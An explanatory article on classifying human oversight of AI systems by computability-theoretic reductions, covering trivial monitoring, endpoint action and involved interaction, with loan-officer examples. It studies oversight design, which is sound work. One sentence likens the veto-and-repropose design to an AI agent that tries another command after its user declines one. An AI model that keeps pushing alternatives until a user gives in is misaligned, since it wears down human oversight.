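# Classifying human oversight of AI systems by how much the human controls

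## What are human oversight and oracle machines?

Human oversight of an AI system is any arrangement that lets a person watch, approve, change or stop what the system does while it is in use. Companies and public bodies present it as a safeguard, and European Union law requires it for high-risk systems. How much the person controls varies greatly between arrangements.

Someone applies to a bank for a loan, and a program scores the application from 0 to 100. The bank can involve a loan officer in the process in at least three ways.

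1. The program approves the loan if the score is 60 or more, refuses it otherwise, and drafts the letter. The officer can let the letter go out or stop it. If the officer stops it, the applicant gets no decision at all.
2. The program condenses the application into a one-page summary with the score on it. The officer reads the page and rules on the loan, and the applicant receives that ruling.
3. The program works through the application with the officer. It might first ask whether the applicant's income is seasonal, and choose its next question according to the answer. After each answer it computes further, until it arrives at a decision.

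In all three cases the bank can truthfully claim that a human is in the loop. Suppose the program gives an applicant 55 points because it has mistaken a year of parental leave for unemployment. If the first officer notices the mistake, they can hold back the refusal but cannot grant the loan. The second officer can grant it if the summary page contains enough to reveal the mistake. The third officer can correct the mistake if a question about the missing year comes up, and the program then uses the correction in everything it computes afterwards.

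A human may also have the formal power to decide but not use it. *Formalising Human-in-the-Loop* (Chiodo, Müller and colleagues, 2025) describes the case of SCHUFA, a German company that computes how likely people are to repay their debts. Banks used SCHUFA's scores to make lending decisions, but relied on them so heavily that in December 2023 the Court of Justice of the European Union treated the scoring itself as an automated decision.

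People who design and regulate AI systems use a few terms for human oversight. "Human-in-the-loop" means that a person takes part in a running system's decisions. "Human-on-the-loop" means that the system runs by itself while a person watches and can intervene. "Human-out-of-the-loop" means that it runs without anyone intervening directly. Some authors add "human-in-command", where people make the high-level decisions about what the system does. Chiodo and colleagues apply these terms only to systems in operation, not to the work people do in training or developing them.

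Writers use these terms differently, though. *AI and Human Oversight* (Kandikatla and Radeljić, 2025) describes a human in command as the ultimate authority over a system. Its example is a researcher who approves, modifies or rejects an AI's predictions of safety risks in a clinical trial, but others would call this researcher a human in the loop. Its example of a human on the loop is a person who receives the difficult cases from a program that processes reports of non-serious side effects. This person decides cases as well as monitoring the program. Similarly, the bank may call the officer at the first loan desk a human in the loop, while Chiodo and colleagues classify someone who can only stop the process as on the loop.

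One way to classify human oversight is to treat the person and the program as a single computation, then examine where the person's answers enter it and what they can change. This approach uses tools from computability theory, the mathematical study of which problems a step-by-step procedure can solve.

### Algorithms and their limits

An algorithm is a finite list of instructions so exact that following them takes no judgement. Euclid's method, an old example, finds the greatest common divisor of two numbers by dividing the larger by the smaller, then repeatedly dividing the previous divisor by the remainder until the remainder is 0. For 48 and 18, the remainders are 12, 6 and 0, so the answer is 6, the last nonzero remainder.

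A function assigns one output to each input. It is *computable* if some algorithm produces the right output for every input after finitely many steps. To make "algorithm" precise, the British mathematician Alan Turing described an imaginary device in 1936, now called a Turing machine, that reads and writes symbols on a tape according to a fixed table of rules. Mathematicians generally accept that such a machine can compute whatever any algorithm can. This claim is called the Church–Turing thesis, after Turing and the American logician Alonzo Church. The bank's score is a computable function of the application, no matter how complicated the bank's model is.

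Some functions are not computable. The best-known example is the *halting problem*, which is to determine whether a given program will ever stop on a given input. Running the program gives an answer only if it stops, because a program that is still running after a year might stop a second later.

No cleverer method works in every case either. Suppose that some algorithm H always gave the right answer. A programmer could then write a program D that takes the text of any program p and uses H to find out whether p stops when given its own text as input. If H's answer is yes, D runs forever, and if it is no, D stops. When D is given its own text, it runs forever if H's answer is that it stops, and stops if H's answer is that it runs forever. H's answer is wrong in both cases, which contradicts the assumption, so H cannot exist.

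### Machines with an oracle

Turing then asked what a machine could do if the answers to such a problem came from outside. *Systems of Logic Based on Ordinals* (1938), Turing's doctoral thesis, printed in 1939, supposes "some unspecified means" of solving a certain class of problems, "a kind of oracle". Turing says of its nature only that it "cannot be a machine". An *oracle machine* follows a table of rules like any other machine, except in one internal state, where it sends the oracle a yes-or-no question and the answer determines which of two states comes next. Turing had come close to this idea in 1936 with machines that pause at certain points until an outside operator makes an arbitrary choice, but had set them aside to study fully automatic ones.

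Chiodo and colleagues use a version in which the answer can be any string of symbols. The machine, T, has a work tape for calculations and a second tape for the oracle. It writes a question w on the oracle tape and enters an oracle state. In a single step, the answer f(w) replaces the question, and T continues. When T halts, the contents of the oracle tape are the output. The output for a given input therefore depends on both T and f. At the loan desk, T is the bank's software and the procedure around it, and f is the officer, so the same software with a different officer may amount to a different lending policy.

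Turing's oracle always answers correctly, but the model allows for loan officers who make mistakes. Chiodo and colleagues treat f as fixed because the developer writes T but has little or no influence on the officer's answers, and so must design T around them. A developer who could predict the answers could build them into the program and do without the officer. The officer may still get tired, learn from experience, or hand over to a colleague at noon, and the model can include these changes if the time of day counts as part of the question. Chiodo and colleagues give the example of radiologists, whose readings of prostate scans grow more pessimistic as the day goes on. Many of the questions at a loan desk have no correct answer in the way that a sum has one, which is part of the reason for putting them to a person.

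As long as nobody has specified f, the machine T has many possible courses on a given input. A *computation tree* is the diagram of them all. Ordinary steps run along a single line, and the line branches wherever the oracle's answer could differ. A very small version of the third loan desk, for one application, has this tree:

```
Is the income seasonal?
├── yes: Do savings cover the slack months?
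│        ├── yes: approve
│        └── no:  approve half the amount
└── no:  Has the employer confirmed the job?
         ├── yes: approve
         └── no:  refuse
```

The tree has four paths and three different outputs. An officer follows only one path, but the whole tree shows every output an officer could produce. After a first answer of "yes", a refusal is no longer possible. Chiodo and colleagues base their three classes of oversight on how an answer changes the set of outputs that remain possible.

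Ordinary software often behaves like an oracle machine, since it waits for a database, a sensor or a user to respond. Soare (2008), in *The Interplay Between Computability and Incomputability*, points out that real computers run programs of this kind far more often than programs that need no outside input.

### Total functions and reductions

A *reduction* is a way of solving one problem using solutions to another. According to Gao's lecture slides, *Reducibility and Degree*, kinds of reduction differ in how and to what extent information about the second problem can be used to answer questions about the first. Three cases matter for oversight, and in the first the oracle contributes nothing.

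In textbooks, a **total function** has an output for every input. Chiodo and colleagues use the term more narrowly, for a computation that the machine completes by itself and whose output does not depend on the oracle. The rule at the first loan desk is an example, because a score of 72 gives "approve" and a score of 55 gives "refuse" regardless of the officer. The officer can stop a result from leaving the bank but cannot produce a different one.

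**Many-one reduction.** Here the machine prepares a single question, and the oracle's answer, unchanged, is the result. In symbols,

g(x) = f(h(x)),

where g is the function to compute, f is the oracle, and h is a computable function, defined for every input, that turns the input into a question. Suppose that an oracle can tell whether a number is even, and the task is to tell whether a number is odd. Let h(x) = x + 1. To find out whether 7 is odd, the machine asks whether 8 is even, and the oracle's "yes" is already the right answer about 7.

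The name refers to how h may turn many inputs into one question. At the second loan desk, h(x) is the summary page and f is the officer's ruling. If two applications produce identical pages, an officer who relies only on the page must treat them alike, even if the full applications differ in ways that matter.

In a **Turing reduction**, the machine may ask the oracle any finite number of questions, use earlier answers to choose later questions, and continue computing after the last answer. Suppose the oracle can tell whether a number is prime, and the task is to find the next prime after x. The machine asks about x + 1, then x + 2, and so on until the answer is "yes". Starting from 13, it needs four questions (14, 15, 16, 17), and starting from 24, it needs five. No fixed number of questions is enough for every x, because gaps between primes can be arbitrarily long. The third loan desk has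 the same form, since the officer's answers guide what comes next.

The American mathematician Emil Post brought both kinds of reduction into the literature. According to Soare, researchers had mostly ignored Turing's passage on oracles for five years when Post published a paper in 1944 that began with many-one and other restricted reductions. Post took up the general kind only in the last section, and named it after Turing.

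Every many-one reduction is also a Turing reduction, since asking one question and passing on the answer is a special case of asking any number of questions. But not every Turing reduction is a many-one reduction, even if the machine asks only one question. The standard example uses the halting problem. Suppose an oracle can tell whether p, a program together with its input, stops. The task is the *complement* of the halting problem, which is to tell whether p runs forever. A Turing reduction can do this easily by asking the oracle whether p stops and reversing the answer.

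A many-one reduction may not flip the oracle's answer. To reduce the complement of the halting problem to the halting problem, it would therefore need a computable function h that turns any program p into a program h(p) that stops exactly when p runs forever. If such an h existed, anyone could compute h(p) and run it alongside p, alternating one step of each. Exactly one of the two programs would eventually stop, and which one it was would show whether p halts. This would solve the halting problem without an oracle, which is impossible, so no such h exists. The same argument rules out a many-one reduction in the other direction, from the halting problem to its complement. Gao states the result more generally, for every set whose members an algorithm can list but for which no algorithm can decide whether a given item belongs.

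A loan program might ask an officer "Is there a reason to refuse this loan?" and approve the loan if the answer is "no". Because the program flips the answer, it does not have the form of a many-one reduction. The bank can usually fix this easily by changing the question to "Should this loan go ahead?" and using the answer unchanged. The outcome is the same as long as the officer answers both wordings consistently. No rewording works for the halting problem. Chiodo and colleagues mention the halting example in a footnote and leave open when the difference matters for human oracles.

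## How do reductions sort oversight designs?

Rules on automated decisions often call for "meaningful" human input without specifying what makes input meaningful, so a bank may try to comply by seating an officer in front of a screen. Maurice Chiodo, Dennis Müller, Paul Siewert, Jean-Luc Wetherall, Zoya Yasmine and John Burden wanted definitions that a developer could not meet "in name only", and built them from the reductions of computability theory. They released their paper in May 2025 and revised it that September. After peer review, they presented it in April 2026 in Rio de Janeiro at the International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR), a major machine learning conference.

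### The design and the person's answers

The scheme separates the oracle machine T, which the developer builds, from the answers f, which the person gives. Chiodo and colleagues write T• for the design alone, with the dot marking the person's place. When an officer with answers f fills that place, the result for an application x is Tᶠ(x).

The classes describe T• and cover every answer a person could give. Two banks with the same software and procedures therefore have the same kind of oversight, even if one employs careful officers and the other careless ones.

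A *human query* is any point at which the person's input enters the computation. Usually the software asks for this input, but an officer may also break in unasked, for example by correcting a figure on the screen or pressing a cancel button. These interventions also count as queries, as if the program asked "Anything to add?" at every moment when the officer could break in, with silence as one possible answer. Without this convention, a supervisor who watches the system and rarely acts would have no place in the computation tree.

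The person may also answer with a stop symbol, which ends the computation and does not count as an output. If it did, an officer who can only hold back a finished letter would be choosing between two outputs, the letter and nothing, and the scheme could not distinguish this officer from one who decides on the loan. Stopping also differs from an output in practice, because someone still has to decide on the stopped application by other means.

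Stopping a system also takes less skill than correcting it. Chiodo and colleagues point out that a person has to be as capable at the task as the system to correct an output, but only has to recognise an error to abort the task. Stopping the system can still be the most valuable thing a person does, for instance if it keeps a wrongful refusal from going out. The classes measure what a person can make the system produce rather than how much harm the person can prevent.

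### Real queries

Some answers change nothing, and the scheme needs a way to discount them. It does this by comparing the branches of the computation tree below each query. For any point v in the tree, let S(v) be the set of outputs that the machine can still reach from v, leaving out stops. A query at v has one branch for each possible answer, and the branches lead to points v₁, v₂ and so on. The query is a **real query** if at least two branches have different sets of possible outputs:

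S(vᵢ) ≠ S(vⱼ) for some i and j.

The loan program that begins by asking whether the applicant's income is seasonal has two real queries on every path. After "yes", the possible outputs are {approve, approve half the amount}. After "no", they are {approve, refuse}. These sets overlap but are not the same, so the first query is real. The second query on each path is real because its two answers lead to different outputs.

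The first version of the paper, from May 2025, had a looser test. There a query was real if more than one output remained possible from that point on, whether or not the answer made any difference to which ones. The following program shows what the revision changed. It asks an idle question before the one that matters:

```
Did the applicant visit a branch?
├── yes: Should this loan go ahead?
│        ├── yes: approve
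│        └── no:  refuse
└── no:  Should this loan go ahead?
         ├── yes: approve
         └── no:  refuse
```

The May wording counts the question about the visit as a real query because approval and refusal are both still possible when the program asks it. It also counts the question about the loan, so every path has two real queries. Under the September wording, the question about the visit is not real, because both of its branches have the set {approve, refuse}, so every path has only one real query. This revision prevents developers from moving a design into a more respectable class by adding questions that don't change the possible outcomes, which the May wording would have allowed.

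One appendix to the revised paper still uses the term in the older sense, warning that it is a terrible oversight at best, and unethical at worst, to design a system that puts "real human queries" to a person and then ignores the answers. Under the September definition, a query whose answer the machine ignores is not real, because its branches are identical.

The stricter test also discounts some questions that matter. Chiodo and colleagues give the example of a machine that tries to guess an integer n, knowing only that n is the sum of two unknown integers m and k. The machine asks whether m is even and then whether k is even. The query about m is not real, because k could be any integer, so neither answer excludes any value of n. The query about k is real, because the two answers together show whether n is even or odd. If the machine had asked only about k, that query would not have been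 real either.

Whether a query is real thus depends on the whole computation, not just the question's wording. The paper's response to the example is that a query has substance only insofar as it leads to a real one, as the question about m does. Still, a count of real queries gives one here, although the machine needs both answers.

### The three classes

Drawn in words, the three arrangements at the loan desk look like this:

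```
Trivial monitoring
application → program → decision → officer releases or stops it

Endpoint action
application → program → summary page → officer → ruling

Involved interaction
application → program → question → officer → program
            → question → officer → program → ... → decision
```

**Trivial monitoring** is a design that includes human queries, but no real ones. Suppose the program has given an applicant 55 points and drafted a refusal. The officer can release the letter or stop it. Stopping it adds no output, so the set of possible outputs is {refuse}. Every officer who lets the process finish gets the same result for the same application, so the machine computes a total function in the paper's narrow sense.

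An **endpoint action** design makes exactly one real query, at the end, and the human's answer is the output. The officer who reads a summary page and rules on the loan has this role. This design corresponds to a many-one reduction. Chiodo and colleagues also require that the design not define a total function.

They need this condition because a many-one reduction can exist even when the oracle contributes nothing. This can happen with any yes-or-no problem that a machine can solve alone and any oracle that answers "yes" to at least one question and "no" to at least one other. The machine works out the solution, asks the oracle whichever of the two questions has that answer, and returns the oracle's reply as the result.

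Chiodo and colleagues apply the condition to the SCHUFA case, in which banks relied heavily on a company's credit scores. A bank that accepts every applicant above a certain score and rejects everyone below it is following a rule that a machine could follow. In their view, this arrangement amounts to a total function, and the human has "slipped back" to trivial monitoring, even though the banks appeared to have an endpoint action because they received a score and then made the lending decision.

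This is hard to reconcile with the definition of a real query, because the computation tree includes every answer a bank could give, and a bank that receives a score of 55 could always approve the loan anyway. The arrangement is an endpoint action if it is judged by its tree, but trivial monitoring if it is judged by how the banks behaved. Someone who applies the classes to a working system needs to say whether they are judging the tree or the behavior.

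**Involved interaction** is a design with more than one real query, possibly with no preset limit. It matches a Turing reduction. Unlike the officer who rules on a summary page, this officer may never state the final decision, because the program can keep computing after the last answer. The small tree about seasonal income belongs here, although it needs at most two answers and so does not use the full power of a Turing reduction.

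These definitions concern what a design always does. A system is an endpoint action only if it contains a many-one reduction and the machine always sends the person a real query. For an involved interaction, the machine must always send more than one. Many banks might prefer a mixed design, in which the program decides the clear cases and refers scores from 50 to 70 to an officer. The officer then has no say over an applicant with 85 points but decides the case of an applicant with 55. No single class fits this whole design, though each individual application falls into one.

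Such claims are hard to check in practice. An auditor can easily confirm that a person is present, and can often recognise the form of a reduction from a description of the workflow. But to show that no path through the program avoids the person, the auditor must rule out every exception, and Chiodo and colleagues accept that their definitions do not make this easier.

The classes also put the older terms in a rough order. The more real queries a design contains, the more the person appears to be in the loop rather than on it.

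### A route planner in three versions

Chiodo and colleagues illustrate the classes with a driver who uses a route planner. In the trivial monitoring version, the driver enters a starting point and a destination, and the planner shows one route, which the driver can take or ignore. In the endpoint action version, the planner shows several routes with labels such as "fastest" and "most fuel efficient", and the driver picks one.

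The involved interaction begins when the driver types "I want to visit my sibling". The planner asks when the driver is travelling, computes for a while, and then asks when they need to arrive, what they need to bring and whether anyone is coming along. Later questions can depend on earlier answers, so the planner could not ask them all at the start. It may finish with a route, but it may also suggest taking the train, going on a day closer to the sibling's birthday, or staying at home because of the weather.

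The last version is clearly the most helpful, partly because of its questions and partly because the developer allows it to recommend trains and other dates. A planner that presented a single list could include those options too. The example also shows that what counts as a human query depends on where the computation starts. A destination that the driver types at the beginning is part of the input x, so it does not count as a human query, even though it determines the route more than anything else the driver does. If the planner asked for the destination halfway through, that request would count as a human query.

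### Why a fallible person can be an oracle

Chiodo and colleagues stress that the formalism makes no assumptions about how people behave, so an oracle can be wrong or inconsistent. An officer could flip a coin each morning to choose their moral outlook for the day, or several officers could share the role, and the machine would still receive an answer to every query.

The machine must treat each of the officer's answers as true to some extent and process it, because a developer who thought the answers were worthless would have no reason to ask for them. This requirement applies to the machine and does not imply that the officer is truthful or wise. The authors advise developers to take into account that an answer may be wrong.

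They compare the person to the source of chance in a random machine to explain how an exact theory can include an unpredictable source. Such a machine consults an oracle whose answers come from something like coin flips. In any single run, the flips have come out one particular way, so the oracle is an ordinary function, and only the choice of function is random. The programmer needs most of the possible functions, but not all of them, to lead to the correct output. Similarly, the developer of a loan procedure does not know which officer will be at the desk or in what mood, and should design a procedure that works with any reasonable set of answers.

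The comparison is limited because a developer rarely knows the odds of an officer's ruling, whereas a programmer knows the odds of a coin. *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (2026) includes the odds in its model of AI debate, a proposed form of oversight in which AI systems argue with each other and a person judges. It represents human judgement as a *stochastic oracle*, which assigns to each question z a random variable O(z) that takes the value 0 or 1. Each time the machine queries the oracle, it receives a fresh sample, even for a repeated question. An officer who would approve a certain borderline application 70% of the time may then approve it in the morning and refuse it in the afternoon.

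Chiodo and colleagues can represent such a change of mind by including the time of day in the question, but their tree records only which answers are possible, not how likely they are. A design stays in the same class whether the officer approves 70% or 99% of borderline cases. A model with probabilities also lets us calculate how often a procedure reaches the right result, which the three classes cannot show.

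Chiodo and colleagues also claim that the person's task is precisely the operation the developer cannot automate. The question may be subjective, may call for life experience or moral judgement, or may depend on circumstances nobody could foresee. *The Ineliminable Anchor* (2026) connects a similar idea to Turing, who distinguished *ingenuity*, which rule-governed operations require, from *intuition*, which someone needs to accept a valid extension of the rules. It argues that a rule-following system cannot make every judgement it needs from its own rules and records. It also observes that Chiodo and colleagues model what the human oracle's answer does once it enters the system, but not where the person gets it from.

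The classification does not need so strong a claim about automation. A language model could give reasonable answers to many of the questions at a loan desk, and the desk would still have an endpoint action if the bank left the ruling to an officer. The paper allows for cases where law or morality requires a person to answer a question that a machine could answer. The person's contribution is then moral and not strictly computational. The tree is the same whether or not a machine could answer the question, because it depends only on the developer having left the answer open.

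The aim is to describe the person and program together as an oracle machine, so that results about such machines can be used to think about oversight. There is no proposal to build oversight systems as Turing machines with tapes.

### Which reduction is the strong one?

Computer scientists usually call a many-one reduction strong and a Turing reduction weak. Chiodo and colleagues reverse these labels because they hold something different fixed.

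Write g ≤ₘ f if the problem g has a many-one reduction to the oracle f, and g ≤ₜ f if it has a Turing reduction. Since every many-one reduction is also a Turing reduction, g ≤ₘ f implies g ≤ₜ f. A computer scientist typically starts with a problem g and asks which oracles would be enough to solve it:

{f : g ≤ₘ f} ⊆ {f : g ≤ₜ f}.

If a machine may use only a many-one reduction, fewer of the possible oracles will let it solve its problem. A many-one reduction is therefore harder to find and shows a closer link between the machine's problem and the oracle's, so it is called strong.

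A developer of an oversight system has a particular person, or at least a particular kind of person, and wants to know what the system could do with that person's help. Now f is fixed and g varies:

{g : g ≤ₘ f} ⊆ {g : g ≤ₜ f}.

For a developer, Turing reductions are stronger than many-one reductions because they make more problems solvable with the same oracle. For example, the complement of the halting problem is Turing reducible to the halting problem but not many-one reducible to it.

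Suppose a loan officer knows every employer in the region but has little experience judging whole applications. In an endpoint action, the officer has to decide on the loan, so the bank would need someone more competent. In an involved interaction, the program can prompt the officer to say whether a certain factory usually rehires its workers in spring, and do the rest of the assessment itself. Chiodo and colleagues conclude that restricting people to endpoint actions limits what a system can achieve with their help.

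This argument compares everything possible with one kind of design to everything possible with another. If asking questions has no drawbacks, the best involved interaction is therefore at least as capable as the best endpoint action. This does not mean that a particular bank would make better loans by asking its officers more questions.

Answering questions takes human effort, so other researchers who model people as oracles try to ask few of them. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (2025) uses nearly the same mathematics. A machine M stands for a plan or a set of instructions in ordinary language, and O(u) is a person's judgement on a question u. The paper mainly considers problems where the answer is "yes" exactly when there is a proof of this that a machine with access to human judgement could check within a time limit T. Checking a long proof directly could take many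 human judgements. The debate is meant to use the AI systems' arguments in place of most of these judgements, so that a broad class of problems can be solved with few questions to the person.

Research on debate treats human judgement as a limited resource and looks for designs that achieve a lot with little of it. Chiodo and colleagues mostly leave this limit out of their mathematics. They note that complexity theory, the study of how much time and memory computations need, has examined oracle machines with limited resources in detail, but they do not pursue the connection. They list human limits such as fatigue separately, among the ways oversight fails.

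### The claimed benefits of more real queries

The authors favour involved interaction and later recommend it to regulators. They claim four benefits for designs with more real queries, arguing from the designs' structure rather than from experiments.

- **More influence.** The person affects more of the process and, through it, the outcome.
- **More room for values.** Each query is another chance for the person to bring in their own judgements and values, which helps to keep the computation in line with them.
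- **Earlier correction.** A person whom the machine consults often can notice and fix a problem before the system produces a final output. A loan officer might realise from a question about an applicant's postcode that the program is using information it should not use.
- **More transparency.** Each time the machine asks a question, it has to express something about its intermediate work in a form that people can understand.

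Chiodo and colleagues expect these benefits together to make the whole system more reliable. They develop the point about transparency furthest, picturing the computation as a black box. In trivial monitoring, the entire computation is hidden. In an endpoint action, a large hidden part comes before one exchange that an observer can follow. In an involved interaction, many such exchanges divide the hidden part into short stretches, which make up a smaller share of the process as the number of questions grows. This assumes that the hidden computation stays about the same size as questions are added. A program could instead run a large model between every two questions. An officer asked whether an income is seasonal would then see the question, but not how much weight the program gave to the answer.

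## What lies between one question and unlimited questions?

Suppose a bank's loan program can ask the loan officer only one question. It drafts plan A, a loan of €20,000 over five years, and asks the officer to approve or reject it. If the officer approves, the program draws up the contract. If the officer rejects it, the program switches to a fallback it has chosen itself, such as €10,000 over three years with a guarantor.

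This approve-or-fallback design fits none of the three classes. The query is real because the two answers lead to different loans, so this is not trivial monitoring. It is not an endpoint action, because the program still has work to do after a "reject". It is not an involved interaction, because that needs more than one real query. Chiodo and colleagues describe such designs as "one round of ping-pong" but leave them for later work. They study only the two extremes, because taking up one intermediate case would invite discussion of many others.

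The officer here supplies one bit of information by choosing between two options. The program supplies the amounts, the terms and the guarantor. An officer in an endpoint action can supply far more, for instance by writing "€14,000 over four years", because the classes are defined by the number of queries, not by how much information an answer can contain.

The developer could turn the design into an endpoint action by computing both plans in advance and asking the officer which one the applicant should get. The two possible loans are the same, but the officer now sees the fallback and may answer differently. An officer who finds €20,000 slightly too much might reject plan A when shown it alone, hoping for €18,000, but still prefer it to €10,000 with a guarantor.

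### One question with work on both sides

Mathematicians have a reduction for exactly this pattern. The computer scientist Klaus Weihrauch introduced it in the late 1980s, and researchers now use *Weihrauch reducibility* to compare problems in analysis, such as finding a point where a continuous function equals zero. In the notation used above for many-one reductions, it has the form

g(x) = k(x, f(h(x))).

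The new part is k, which computes the output from the original input and the oracle's answer. *Infinite Oracle Queries in Type-2 Machines (Extended Abstract)* (Pauly, 2009) derives the formula by splitting a machine that consults its oracle once into two ordinary machines, one that writes the question and one that computes the output.

In the approve-or-fallback design, h drafts plan A, and k turns the application and the officer's answer into a loan. In the *strong* version, g(x) = k(f(h(x))), k receives only the answer. If that answer is yes or no, the bank can produce only two outputs across all its applicants, such as two standard letters. Brattka, Gherardi and Pauly (2017), in *Weihrauch Complexity in Computable Analysis*, consider this an unnatural way to use an oracle, because the machine must discard everything it computed before asking.

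Weihrauch's theory suits human oracles in one respect. Its problems may have several correct solutions, and a reduction has to work with whichever one the oracle gives, just as a loan procedure has to work with any reasonable ruling. But the theory requires the machine to use the oracle exactly once, and Brattka and colleagues point out that this can be an obstacle if the oracle accepts only complicated questions. A bank that must consult an officer about every application could have the same difficulty when a case is too simple to raise a sensible question.

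Pauly notes that limits on the number of questions do not carry over from one link of a chain to the next. If the program asks the officer two questions, and the officer has to ask a manager two questions to answer each, the manager answers four. For an open number of questions, *Variants of the chain-antichain principle in reverse mathematics* (2025) uses a game devised by the logicians Denis Hirschfeldt and Carl Jockusch. One player poses a problem and answers questions. The other player, who stands for the program, must follow a computable strategy and wins by producing a solution.

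### When a rejection brings another proposal

The approve-or-fallback program carries out its second plan without asking. Suppose instead that it has a list of N different offers, y₁ to y_N, and proposes them in order until the officer approves one, which it carries out. If the officer rejects the first N − 1 offers, the program carries out y_N without asking.

An officer who wants offer y_k can reject the k − 1 offers before it and approve y_k, or let it go through if it is the last. Every offer on the list is therefore a possible output. The query about any earlier offer y_i is real, because its two branches have different sets of possible outputs:

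- after "approve": {y_i}
- after "reject": {y_{i+1}, ..., y_N}.

If the list has one offer, the officer has no real query to answer. This is trivial monitoring if the officer can also stop the process. A list of two offers gives the approve-or-fallback design. With 1,000 offers, the officer can use vetoes to choose any of 1,000 outcomes, rejecting offers until the preferred one appears and then approving it. Each answer still supplies only one bit. An AI agent that tries another command after its user declines one works similarly.

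The strict definition of an involved interaction requires more than one real query on every path. An officer who approves the first offer answers only one, so the design is not an involved interaction, however long the list is. It therefore falls outside all three classes.

Choosing by rejection is slow. If each of the 1,000 offers is equally likely to be the one the officer wants, the officer gives about 500 answers on average and 999 at worst. The program could instead split the list in half, ask which half contains the wanted offer, and repeat with that half. Ten questions would be enough, because 2¹⁰ = 1,024. But halving the list only works if the officer already knows which offer they want and where it is. An officer who sees one offer at a time only has to judge that offer, though they may not know whether a better one is coming.

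The program also controls which offers are on the list. If it has recorded a year of parental leave as unemployment, all 1,000 offers may include a surcharge for unstable work, and the officer can't remove it by rejecting offers. The officer would need a way to say why they are rejecting them, and the program would have to use that reason in its next offer.

### Fixed and dependent questions

A program asks *fixed* questions if it can list them all before it asks the first one, which is how *Quantum Bounded Query Complexity* defines a non-adaptive machine. It asks *dependent* questions if an answer can change what it asks next. Several reductions between many-one and Turing reductions limit the questions in different ways:

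- **Truth-table reduction.** The program writes out all its questions in advance, along with a rule that gives an output for every combination of answers. The number of questions may grow with the input. For example, there could be one question for each job the applicant has held.
- **Bounded truth-table reduction.** The questions are again fixed, and one limit on their number holds for every input, as with a standard form of 20 questions.
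- **Bounded Turing reduction**, also known as a weak truth-table reduction. The program may choose its questions as it goes along, but it can compute beforehand a finite list that includes every question it will need. Unlike a truth-table reduction, it may run forever if it receives wrong answers.

In the earlier search for the next prime after x, no fixed number of questions is enough for every x. But every x above 1 has a prime between x and 2x, so the program could list its questions at the start. For x = 13, it would ask about the numbers from 14 to 26, although it needs only the first four answers. The procedure then has the form of a truth-table reduction, but not of a bounded one.

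To fix the questions of the small loan program about seasonal income in advance, the bank would put all three on one form and use this table:

| Income seasonal? | Savings cover slack months? | Employer confirmed job? | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| yes | yes | either | approve |
| yes | no | either | approve half the amount |
| no | either | yes | approve |
| no | either | no | refuse |

Two dependent questions have become three fixed ones, and one of the three answers is always irrelevant. The waste grows quickly with longer conversations. A program that asks 20 dependent yes-or-no questions may have one possible first question, two possible second questions, four possible third questions and so on. Written out beforehand, that makes

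1 + 2 + 4 + ... + 2¹⁹ = 2²⁰ − 1 = 1,048,575 questions.

At ten seconds each, an officer could answer 20 questions in under four minutes, but the complete list would take about 121 days without a break. The list is shorter if different branches share questions. Gasarch's *Gems in the Field of Bounded Queries* gives the general rule that 2ⁿ − 1 fixed questions can replace n dependent ones if the program always finishes, even after wrong answers. Otherwise, the program might run forever on one branch without reaching the next question, and nobody could complete the list.

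Twenty yes-or-no questions have 2²⁰ = 1,048,576 possible combinations of answers, whether the questions are fixed or depend on earlier answers. Dependent questions therefore don't give the officer more outcomes to choose from, but they let the program ask about what matters for each applicant instead of asking the same 20 questions about everyone.

Some designs fall between these two cases because they ask questions in rounds. *Hausdorff Reductions and the Exponential Hierarchies* (2024) defines machines that may send several batches of fixed questions, with later batches depending on earlier answers. A bank that sends the officer one form in the morning and a follow-up form in the afternoon uses two rounds, however many boxes each form has.

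### Is a fixed series one large question?

Chiodo and colleagues discuss a route planner that asks the driver a fixed series of questions, such as whether speed or efficiency matters more and how far apart fuel stations may be. They first classify it as an involved interaction because it has several real queries. They then argue that the planner could ask all the questions at the end as "one (big) question" and do only a trivial operation afterwards. On this view, the design essentially has a single real query, which makes it slightly stronger than an endpoint action but weaker than an involved interaction.

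The argument changes the oracle. If f is the function that gives the driver's answer to a single question, the planner now needs a different function:

F(q₁, ..., qₙ) = (f(q₁), ..., f(qₙ)).

For a short form this hardly matters, because a driver who can answer three questions separately can usually answer them together. But the equation also requires each answer to be the same as if its question had been asked alone. A loan officer who sees a question about savings next to one about gambling may answer the savings question differently. Chiodo and colleagues also allow the planner to compute between questions. If it uses the fourth answer to calculate a figure in the fifth question, the fifth question cannot be written in advance, so the planner cannot bundle the questions even though their number is fixed.

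Bundling questions makes a great difference for some oracles. Suppose that a program must determine which of n items belong to a set A that no algorithm can decide, and that its oracle answers membership questions about A one at a time. Gasarch proves that n − 1 fixed questions to this oracle are never enough. With two or more items, one question is therefore not enough unless the program gets a new oracle that accepts bundles.

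An oracle can also contain the same knowledge in a more convenient form. In *On the Query Complexity of Sets* (1996), Beigel, Gasarch and colleagues studied how to determine whether an odd number of n items belong to a set. They found pairs of sets that truth-table reductions can translate into each other, but solving this problem takes n fixed questions about one set and a single question about the other. They conclude that when questions are limited, how information is packaged matters more than the set's Turing degree, the usual measure of how hard a set is to compute.

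The same applies to people. A loan officer may be able to answer 20 yes-or-no questions about an applicant but not "Which of these 1,048,576 profiles fits the applicant?", even though both requests call for the same information.

Bundling questions also affects the classification. A program that sends 20 real questions one after another has an involved interaction. If it puts them on one page with a single "submit" button and then computes the result, it arguably makes one real query followed by more machine work, like the approve-or-fallback design. An auditor would need a rule for counting the questions on a form, and the definitions do not provide one.

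### When does an extra question add power?

*Bounded-query theory* studies what a machine can compute with a limited number of oracle questions. Richard Beigel and William Gasarch founded it independently in the 1980s. *Bounded Queries in Recursion Theory*, a set of teaching slides, introduces it with three programs and an oracle for the halting problem. The task is to find out which of the three programs stop. Asking about each one takes three questions, but two are enough:

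1. Ask whether at least two of the programs stop. This is a legitimate question for the oracle, because one can write a program that runs all three and stops once two of them have stopped.
2. If the answer is "yes", ask whether all three stop. If it is "no", ask whether at least one does.
3. The number of programs that stop is now known. Run all three until that many have stopped. The others never will.

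By the same method, ten questions settle 1,000 programs if each question can depend on earlier answers, while Gasarch's theorem on fixed questions shows that 999 questions chosen in advance cannot. In *Terse, Superterse, and Verbose Sets* (1993), Beigel, Gasarch and colleagues name this dependence as a key reason why fewer questions are needed.

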